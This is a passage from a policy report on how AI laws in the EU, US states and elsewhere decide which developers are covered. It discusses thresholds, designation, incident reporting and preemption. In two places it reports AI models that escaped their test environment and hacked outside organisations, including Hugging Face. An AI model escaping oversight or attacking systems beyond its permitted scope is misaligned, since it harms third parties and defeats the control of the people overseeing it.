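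- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far customers rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move to another

The authorities notify a supplier before designating it, and the supplier can submit objections. A supplier that is not on the list can ask to join it. The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, on November 18, 2025. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, as well as the data company Bloomberg, telecoms companies such as Deutsche Telekom, and consultancies such as Accenture.

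One of the three authorities then takes the lead in overseeing each company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. It can fine a company for refusing to cooperate, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The pressure to follow recommendations comes mostly through customers, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the company.

This is the best existing model for measuring dependence, because the information comes from the customers, who know what they use the service for. The criteria also cover how easily customers could switch, which a count of users does not measure. A bank that drafts emails with a language model could probably change models in an afternoon. If it had spent a year testing a fraud detector built on that model, changing would be slow and risky, but the bank would still count as one customer.

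DORA's first list of designated providers included no company that mainly develops AI models. Some models are still within its reach because Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to them through their clouds. DORA covers outages and security failures, so a designation would do little about a model that worked reliably and helped someone build a weapon. But the design could help with failures that affect many deployers at once. A health ministry, for example, could copy it by asking hospitals to register the AI services on which patient care depends.

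### A hospital, a vendor and a model developer

A hospital puts a chatbot on its website that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to come to the emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. It bought the chatbot from a vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. About 20,000 patients use it each year. Of the 400 who need emergency care, it tells one in twenty, or 20 a year, to stay at home.

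If the vendor has 200 such customers, its chatbot serves 4 million patients a year, or about 333,000 a month, which is less than 1 percent of the DSA's threshold. The developer may count the vendor as a single business user. The chatbot would meet neither of the EU's reach thresholds, even though it makes 4,000 dangerous mistakes a year, but the AI Act's list of uses should cover it as emergency triage.

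Suppose the developer now replaces the model with a version that is better at most things but misses one emergency in ten. Each hospital's mistakes rise from 20 to 40 a year, or fewer than two extra a month, which its staff could easily attribute to bad luck. Across all 200 hospitals, that adds up to 4,000 extra mistakes a year, about 77 a week, and the vendor could spot the change within days if the hospitals reported their cases. The duties of the hospitals and the vendor therefore have to be designed to work together.

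| Organisation | What it controls | Sensible duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Which patients use the chatbot, and what happens when it is wrong | Offer a phone line staffed by nurses; compare chat logs with later emergency admissions; report mistakes to the vendor; switch the chatbot off if necessary |
| Vendor | The instructions, medical content and tests of the finished product | Test it on realistic cases before sale and after every model change; collect reports from all hospitals; tell patients they are talking to a machine |
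| Model developer | The model, its safeguards and its updates | Document known weaknesses; announce changes early; keep the old version available while vendors test the new one |

Much of this matches the AI Act, which treats the vendor as the provider of the high-risk system and the hospital as its deployer. The developer must give documentation of its model's abilities and limits to companies that build on the model. Since August 2026, new chatbots have had to be built so that people know they are talking to a machine. The vendor's and hospital's remaining duties for emergency triage start in December 2027. The Act does not generally require a developer to keep an old version running, so the vendor should get that promise in its contract.

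If hospital managers skip the vendor and set up a general office chatbot to sort emergency patients, the AI Act treats the hospital as the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new and sensitive purpose. The hospital then owes the vendor's duties as well as its own, including documentation and testing that it probably doesn't have the staff to do. A nurse who pastes symptoms into the same chatbot without telling anyone creates much the same danger, and the hospital may not find out until something goes wrong.

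## Choosing who applies the test and who may change it

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses an office chatbot to sort emergency patients takes on a provider's duties, and it has to recognise this for itself, which is called self-assessment. Lawmakers can instead let an authority decide that a named organisation or model is covered, which is called designation. Or they can use a rebuttable presumption, which treats everyone above a set threshold as covered unless they prove otherwise.

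### Who has the facts

A developer knows how much compute it used, what its model did in tests and whether its own staff already rely on the model. Officials can look up a listed company's revenue, but they have to ask the developer for most of the other information. Procedures for applying the test differ in how they handle officials' reliance on developers for information, and in what happens when someone applies the test incorrectly.

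| Procedure | Information needed | Who holds it | What happens on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation's own compute, revenue or uses of AI | The organisation | A firm that wrongly counts itself out files nothing, and officials may never notice. A firm that wrongly counts itself in does needless work. |
| Designation | Enough evidence about one model or company to defend the decision in court | Mostly the organisation, so officials must ask or investigate | A firm that officials overlook owes nothing and has broken no rule. A firm they wrongly choose can appeal. |
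| Rebuttable presumption | One simple figure, then evidence about the particular model | The organisation | A harmless firm above the line can argue its way out. A dangerous one below the line stays out. |

Self-assessment costs the state little, but some firms don't come forward. Compliance with the AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content gives an idea of how many, because outsiders can check it. In the first week of enforcement, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and judged that about 20 models, roughly a third of the total, lacked one. Only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, appeared to have published a summary.

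Some of the gaps may be honest disagreements. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab could not tell whether that broke the rule, because Sol might not need a separate summary if OpenAI had built it on Luna. Outsiders cannot do the same count for models with systemic risk, because providers notify the Commission privately.

Designation doesn't depend on firms coming forward, but it is slow. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, although OpenAI had published the user numbers itself. Designating a model for its abilities requires evidence that is much harder to get.

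### The EU's procedure for models with systemic risk

The AI Act combines three procedures. Providers assess their own models, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models that the first two procedures miss.

Suppose a provider called Larch decides on March 1 to do a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the European Commission by March 15, before the model exists, because the Commission's *Article 52* starts the two-week notice period when a provider learns that it will cross the threshold.

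When it notifies the European Commission, Larch may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The usual argument is that the model will not match the most advanced models of the time. Because there is no finished model to test, Larch can submit forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, extrapolated from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. Larch has the burden of proof. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives Larch a better case than a run ten times as large.

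Larch cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. If it plans a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, the Commission will still treat the model as posing systemic risk and count the filter as part of Larch's work to reduce that risk. This is sensible, because a provider could otherwise use a filter to avoid the duties that require it to check whether the filter works.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send Larch a draft decision and let it see the file. The final decision must give reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it, and Larch must meet the full duties in the meantime. If the Commission agrees with Larch in September, the duties end on the day Larch is notified, and Larch receives no compensation for the work it has already done. Larch must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

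If a provider fails to notify the European Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the date the model met the condition. To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can consider the listed criteria, which include test results, the number of users and access to tools. It has said in preliminary guidance that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

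The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An alert is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or appears to meet the conditions for systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which helps because the experts have no inside knowledge.

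If the Commission designates a model that falls below the threshold, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The provider can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, but the duties still apply during the case unless the court suspends them.

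This procedure grows weaker over time because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones of its day. A model released in 2029 with the abilities of the best 2026 models could escape classification, even if those abilities could still help a novice make a pathogen.

The power to designate also covers only general-purpose models. If officials learned of the twenty-person company's virology model, they would first have to show that it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and then that it is equivalent to the leading models. A specialised model might meet neither condition.

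### What the Commission has done with these powers

Providers have had to notify the European Commission since August 2, 2025, but for the first year it could not compel or fine anyone. The Commission says that in that period its AI Office received information from providers, and most of the relevant companies signed the Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2026) reported an official's complaint in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

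Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026 it had apparently not published a list, announced a designation, or said how many notifications it had received. Part of the explanation may be that providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But without a list, a company that builds products on a model cannot look up whether the model's developer has the heavier duties, and researchers cannot point out a model that is missing.

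The scientific panel could hardly have sent an alert in the first year, because it had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) came out at the end of July. That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from "a corporate blog post", according to the Chinese business daily Yicai.

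The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office must therefore have a working list of such models, even if the public has not seen it.

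*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office. That is a good use of the power because it reaches the firms that self-assessment is most likely to miss. A company that never notified could claim that it had misjudged its compute, but once it receives a formal request, it risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

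The Commission can now also learn about models through a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be more useful for deciding who is covered, because an employee can know that a training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP when nobody outside the company does.

The Commission's formal enforcement powers took effect in August, but it still calls dialogue its "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way nothing changed. This may simply be realistic. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Outside estimates put between 18 and 33 models above the threshold, and disputes over classification would take staff away from testing.

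The first serious dispute is over what the law covers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, and a provider's accurate compute estimate and timely notification would not settle that question.

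### What New York and Illinois ask developers to file

The American state laws rely on self-assessment. A developer compares its training compute and revenue with the statute's definitions and acts on the result without official confirmation. The laws provide no procedure for arguing that a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is harmless.

New York adds a register of large frontier developers, each of which must file a statement naming itself and its owners with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Ownership matters because affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold. The office also uses the register to determine which companies to charge for its costs, which gives a borderline company a small reason to stay off it.

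The Illinois filings, such as incident reports, concern what a developer does, and so will the yearly audits that start in 2028. But a company hires an auditor only if it believes the law covers it, so the audits cannot identify a developer that has wrongly decided it is not covered.

New York's office has a better chance of finding a developer that should have registered but didn't, because there are so few candidates. If the register lists four companies and a fifth is advertising a model that plainly took a huge training run, an official can call and ask about it. This works for famous laboratories but less well for a company like Aster, which has huge training runs but no product and almost no revenue, because officials would first have to know about it.

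### What a designation has to explain

An authority that designates a company has to defend its choice of that company. A famous American case shows how this can go wrong.

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators. It could place a company other than a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress might threaten the country's financial stability. The Council first applied a numerical filter, looking more closely at companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed at least one other threshold, such as $20 billion of debt. In December 2014 the Council designated MetLife, then the largest American life insurer. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation as arbitrary and capricious, the usual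 ground on which American courts overturn agency decisions that lack adequate reasons.

She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance. In 2012 it had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and considered only what would follow. An agency may change its approach if it admits and explains the change, but the Council denied making one.

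The Council also had not properly estimated the harm. It added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without working out how much they would probably lose. If ten banks have each lent an insurer $1 billion against $900 million of good collateral, for example, their total exposure is $10 billion, but they can lose only about $1 billion.

The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Under the statute, it had to weigh any other risk-related factors it deemed "appropriate". The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court had read that word as requiring an agency to consider cost.

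The ruling has limits as a precedent. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. In 2019 the Council added an assessment of likelihood and a comparison of costs and benefits to its guidance, and in 2023 it removed both.

Still, an American agency that designated an AI model would be wise to prepare for the same objections. It would need test results for that model and an account of how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and it would need to follow whatever method it had announced. If Congress does not want the agency to weigh the developer's costs or estimate how likely a disaster is, the statute should say so. Secret evidence, such as results from the classified cyber benchmark, makes all of this harder.

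EU courts also generally hold the Commission to its published guidelines unless it explains why it departed from them. The Commission has promised to consider benchmark scores and other evidence as well as compute, so a decision that cited only compute would be easy to challenge.

Once a legislature has written a numerical threshold into statute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, the state does not have to prove that each model above it is dangerous. This is a strong practical reason to cover most developers by a threshold and designate developers individually only in exceptional cases.

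The financial regulators' experience also shows that officials can empty a list. The Council had also designated GE Capital, AIG and Prudential. It released GE Capital in 2016, after the company had sold much of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. With MetLife gone too, no companies remained on the list. A new government that dislikes a regulatory scheme can end it this way without asking Congress to repeal the law.

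### Who may move the line

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power before it passed the bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act also relied on yearly recommendations, which would have had no effect until Congress acted.

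This process is slow even when everyone agrees. If the department recommends a new threshold on January 1, 2027, the legislature might pass a bill by September, and an ordinary California statute would then take effect on January 1, 2028. By then, the compute used for leading models will have quadrupled if it keeps doubling every six months. Congress would probably take much longer, since it has yet to pass a law of this kind.

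The European Commission can move faster. It can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts itself under powers a law gives it. The change can take effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend this period to six months.

The Commission has not moved this quickly. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on updating the threshold, which was already widely seen as outdated. More than a year later the figure is still 10²⁵. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 also gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, on which designations below the threshold depend. The delay probably has several causes. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting to the market and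 keeping the law predictable, and France and Germany had been pushing for a higher figure.

Predictability matters more when a threshold falls than when it rises. Suppose a developer is halfway through a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. The developer now has duties that should have begun with pre-training, such as protecting the weights, and may have to stop and rebuild its security. If the threshold rises, the developer has less to do. A reduction therefore needs advance notice and should apply only to runs that start after a set date.

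When the threshold is raised, the bigger worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Every company near the threshold gains if it rises, while the people who benefit from keeping it low are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Developers also know best what their models can do, so officials depend on them for evidence. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show how companies make safety judgements, such as when to stop testing, without dictating their decisions.

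Legislatures face this pressure too. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold to meet opponents' concerns. But a legislature makes such changes in public, and voters can find out who voted for them. An agency's decision may attract attention only from the companies that asked for it.

A fixed timetable helps with both regulatory capture and delay. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. If officials must publish a decision every year, they cannot quietly do nothing, and companies cannot choose when the question comes up.

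A legislature could also give the agency a limited power, such as setting the compute threshold once a year anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with six months' notice before a lower figure applies. Before raising the threshold, the agency would have to publish how many models would no longer be covered and what tests had shown those models could do.

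## Keeping the lists of different jurisdictions consistent

An agency can keep its own list current by reviewing its threshold every year, but developers sell the same models across jurisdictions, and other governments review their thresholds on different schedules or not at all. As of the end of 2026, three American states have nearly identical scope rules, the EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of theirs, and no institution is responsible for keeping the rules aligned.

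### Where the laws agree and where they part

The table compares five laws that are in force or about to take effect.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Where it reaches | Start | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No |
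| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The definitions mention no place | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Developers must file a statement to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly |
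| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure in a government decree | Conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users | January 2026 | No fixed deadline | No |

Britain is missing because it has so far relied on voluntary commitments from companies.

The three state laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". Developers release a model nationwide at once, so they will follow the states' rules everywhere. According to the law firm, the laws still differ in the agency in charge, audits, and whistleblower protection, which New York lacks.

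A company can also be on two lists that carry very different penalties. South Korea uses the same compute threshold as the American states, but it caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The differences in territorial reach matter little for a developer with customers everywhere, but more for a foreign company that only publishes weights. If someone in Chicago downloads its model, that probably counts as deployment in Illinois, but the state has few ways to collect a penalty from a company with no office or bank account in the United States.

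### One theft under five laws

Birch, the invented vendor with $6 billion in revenue and a model above every threshold, sells in all five jurisdictions. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers find that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Nobody has been harmed. At noon on Thursday, March 16, Birch learns that the thief has used the copy to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient has died.

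| Rules | Report due for the theft | Report due for the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday, March 11 | Sunday, March 26 |
| New York and Illinois | None | Noon on Sunday, March 19 |
| California | None | Friday, March 31 |
| South Korea | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |

The state laws set no deadline for reporting the theft because they cover stolen weights only when someone dies or is injured. If the thief could still access the hospital's systems, Birch would also have to alert the police or another public safety authority by noon on March 17.

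Birch would write five reports, two of them for the EU, and send them to five offices, because Illinois requires a copy for both its attorney general and its emergency management agency. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois report needs only the incident's date, why it counts as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Birch's lawyers could adapt one draft for all five offices in an afternoon.

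Officials lose more than Birch does, because the three states might not learn of the theft until after the patient's death, while the EU's AI Office would know by March 11. If Illinois had known, its agency could have warned hospitals. In this case, the definition of an incident makes a bigger difference than the gap between the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines, which gets most of the attention in comparisons of these laws.

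Two federal proposals would have closed this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act did not make reporting depend on actual harm, so Birch would have had to report the theft within 15 days, by March 21. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any unauthorised access to the weights and sets a 72-hour deadline, which Birch would have had to meet by the morning of March 9.

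### The same number, counted differently

California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ FLOP, but which models a threshold covers also depends on what compute counts toward it. The Illinois definition counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. The European Commission has published guidelines on such questions, but the states so far have only the short wording of their statutes.

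Suppose a developer called Elm spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2.5 × 10²⁵ on generating private training data. New York's new office can write detailed rules and might, like the Commission, count everything that contributed to the model's abilities. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁶, making the model a frontier model in New York. California's attorney general might read the statute as covering only the training itself, which comes to 8.5 × 10²⁵. Elm would then have no obligations in California for this model, not even the short report, although both statutes set the same compute threshold.

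Researchers do not agree on how to count compute either. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) includes data curation and testing in a model's development, whereas the Commission leaves testing out. The paper also raises the question of how to treat two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning.

That question could matter a great deal to small companies. One might download a model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adjust it using a tiny fraction of that compute. If the count includes the original run, the company has arguably trained a frontier model, but if it includes only the company's own compute, the company is far below the threshold. The statutes' wording allows either reading, and three states could settle on different ones.

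Copying a definition can also introduce mistakes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act copies the states' compute definition but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". It defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Those changes may use no training compute. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but until then a developer close to the threshold would have to guess.

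The states' definitions could easily have differed more. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's act originally also covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that rule and the old cost test with California's language. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, uses no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. It would probably cover all four of the invented developers from the discussion of company size, while California's heavier duties apply only to Birch and Dune.

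Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge further over time, and the procedures for updating them make that likely. California's yearly recommendations start in January 2027 and Illinois's start in 2029, while the European Commission follows its own timetable. Even if all three agreed on a new figure, they would probably adopt it in different years.

### The fight over preemption

A federal law could end these differences by overriding state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Congress first tried this in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state AI laws inside a budget bill. The ban would have covered nearly every state law that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise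 Compliance*. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The White House then turned to an executive order, issued in December 2025, that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026)). EPIC is right about presidents but overstates the point about agencies. A regulation can displace state law when Congress has given the agency that power, though Congress has passed no frontier AI law that grants it.

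In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a single national standard to avoid "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations," though its proposal would still leave the states some authority (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was much narrower than the 2025 ban. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on how people use AI and general laws such as those against fraud. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have remained enforceable, but if it also required developers to change how they train or test the model, a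 court would have had to decide whether it regulated development.

Representative Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the clause would also have displaced a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Developers that also sell in the EU would have saved little work, because the EU requires a similar summary.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates joined them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered it the best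 attempt at a federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Together, the draft's scope rule and preemption clause would have left Aster, the invented start-up that sells almost nothing, off every American list for three years. Aster fell below the draft's revenue floor, and the preemption clause would have stopped California from applying its lighter duties instead.

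The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), tied preemption to the duties it created. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, but would keep their laws on the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchases. The summary names the three state frontier laws as the target, but "new" obligations might not include ones a state had already enacted. California could therefore have argued that SB 53 survived, though the companies would have disputed this.

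### After the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and the leading bills have changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills on December 4 and reported that none would preempt stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which her former co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined. Another is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

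The third, the SAFE AI Act, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and her Republican colleague Celeste Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The sponsors have published only an outline and a discussion draft.

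The three bills would not by themselves make the lists consistent, because they would create new federal duties and leave the states free to add more. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. The president can also veto a bill that lacks preemption, which his administration has repeatedly requested.

Meanwhile, the administration is making demands of developers without a statute. SI Force, a White House body on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a year before the audits in Illinois begin.

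### The case for one national rule

A state law on model development affects people who never voted for the legislature that passed it. A developer trains a model once, so if Illinois required a change to the training, customers in Texas would get the changed model too. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified tests that no state can match, and it can negotiate with other countries. A state emergency agency makes little sense as the main regulator of a model that could help a foreign army attack the power grid.

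More states could also adopt their own definitions. Reason's article warns that compliance would become harder if five or ten more did. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 early but would prefer a consistent federal approach, and that OpenAI and Meta gave the state laws soft support but warned that a patchwork of them could hamper innovation.

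The cost of the patchwork is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster both compare the state laws in detail for companies that must comply, but neither estimates the cost of the differences. A rough calculation suggests that complying with copies of the same law would be cheap. Suppose each additional state cost a developer $500,000 a year in legal work and fees, and twenty more states joined. The total would be $10 million a year, or 0.25 percent of what Birch spends on AI research. For Dune, the carmaker's small laboratory, it would be 2.5 percent, which is noticeable but not ruinous.

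Costs would rise sharply if two states made incompatible demands, for example if one required a developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. The three existing laws don't conflict in this way. The argument for preemption therefore rests mostly on predictions about future state laws.

### The case for the states

The best argument for the states is that they are the only American regulators with frontier AI laws in force. If Congress had passed the 2025 ban, nobody would have had a legal duty to publish a safety framework. Even the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate as the strongest of the three bills, would delay most of its measures by 18 months. If it passed in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029.

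States also test policies on a smaller scale. CSIS notes that the heaviest state proposals failed and the moderate ones became law, and it thinks federal legislators should learn from this. Singer and colleagues expect California's early experience to provide evidence for federal policy. The basic design has support across political lines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

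Enforcement is also harder to stop when there are several enforcers. If a new administration emptied a federal list of AI developers, as one did with a list of large financial companies, the attorneys general of three states could still act.

This case weakens if the states' laws diverge. Singer and colleagues want California to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, which would take its law beyond the text it shares with New York and Illinois. The states also don't oppose preemption in principle. California and Illinois both stop their own cities from regulating frontier AI, for much the same reasons the federal government gives for stopping the states.

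### Ways to keep the lists aligned

If a single authority like the EU's AI Office keeps the list, France and Poland cannot disagree about whether a model is on it. But a provider the office overlooks is missing from the list in all 27 countries.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have set up something similar in the Commerce Department, with one public register of large developers. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the incident reports and sue for penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would have put theirs on hold. The official in charge could have raised the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lowered them. Because the states would also have been barred from acting, only another act of Congress could have lowered a threshold that had become too high.

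A second approach is to let compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with state law. All three states already allow for this. In Illinois, the emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general, lists federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that declares it will rely on a listed federal rule complies with the matching part of the Illinois law as long as it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal rule, it loses that protection and the state can take it to court.

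This design keeps the states as a backup while sparing companies duplicate work. It is better than outright preemption while it is unclear whether a federal regime will work. One weakness is that each state decides what counts as equivalent. Illinois requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, so a federal rule could satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

Second, it only works for companies that the federal law also covers. Dune is a large frontier developer in Illinois because of its parent's revenue, but under the July FRONTIER Act it would become one only after spending at its present rate for years. Until then, it would have no federal audit to rely on and would still need a separate audit for Illinois.

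Jurisdictions can also recognise one another's paperwork without a federal law. Illinois accepts a developer's published model card in place of the state's transparency report if the card contains the required items. New York could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that a developer follows its own framework. Recognition is easier when the paperwork was written for the broader law. A framework written for the EU's Code of Practice addresses large-scale manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so an American state could accept most of it. A framework written only for California would leave out some of the risks the EU requires developers to address.

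Confidential reports are harder to share because officials need a secure channel and a legal right to pass them on. European governments rarely consulted one another about their essential operators, partly because they lacked a secure channel.

Sharing lists helps regulators find a developer that has filed nowhere, but recognising each other's documents does not. Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that file with it. California has no register, so its attorney general could compare the Illinois list with the frameworks that companies have published and ask any listed company without one to explain.

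The last remedy is for jurisdictions to use the same text, which the states have more or less done by copying California. To keep the text consistent, Reason's article proposes tying state definitions to shared national and international standards. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities. A shared definition would change everywhere on the same day, but a state that adopted it would be relying on a federal agency to set the scope of its law, and some state constitutions limit how far a legislature may adopt another body's future decisions.

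A common manual for counting compute would be much easier to agree on. New York's office could write one under its existing powers, starting from the Commission's guidelines, and officials in California and Illinois could announce that they will read their own statutes the same way. Elm would then know before training whether it was building a frontier model, and the answer would be the same in all three states.

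## Closing the gaps that let organisations fall outside

Even if every American state counted compute in the same way, some organisations with dangerous models would still have no heightened obligations. Some will have arranged their affairs to stay outside the law's scope, as a bank does when it stops growing at $9.9 billion in assets because stricter rules begin at $10 billion. Others, like the twenty-person virology company, fall outside it because they need only small models.

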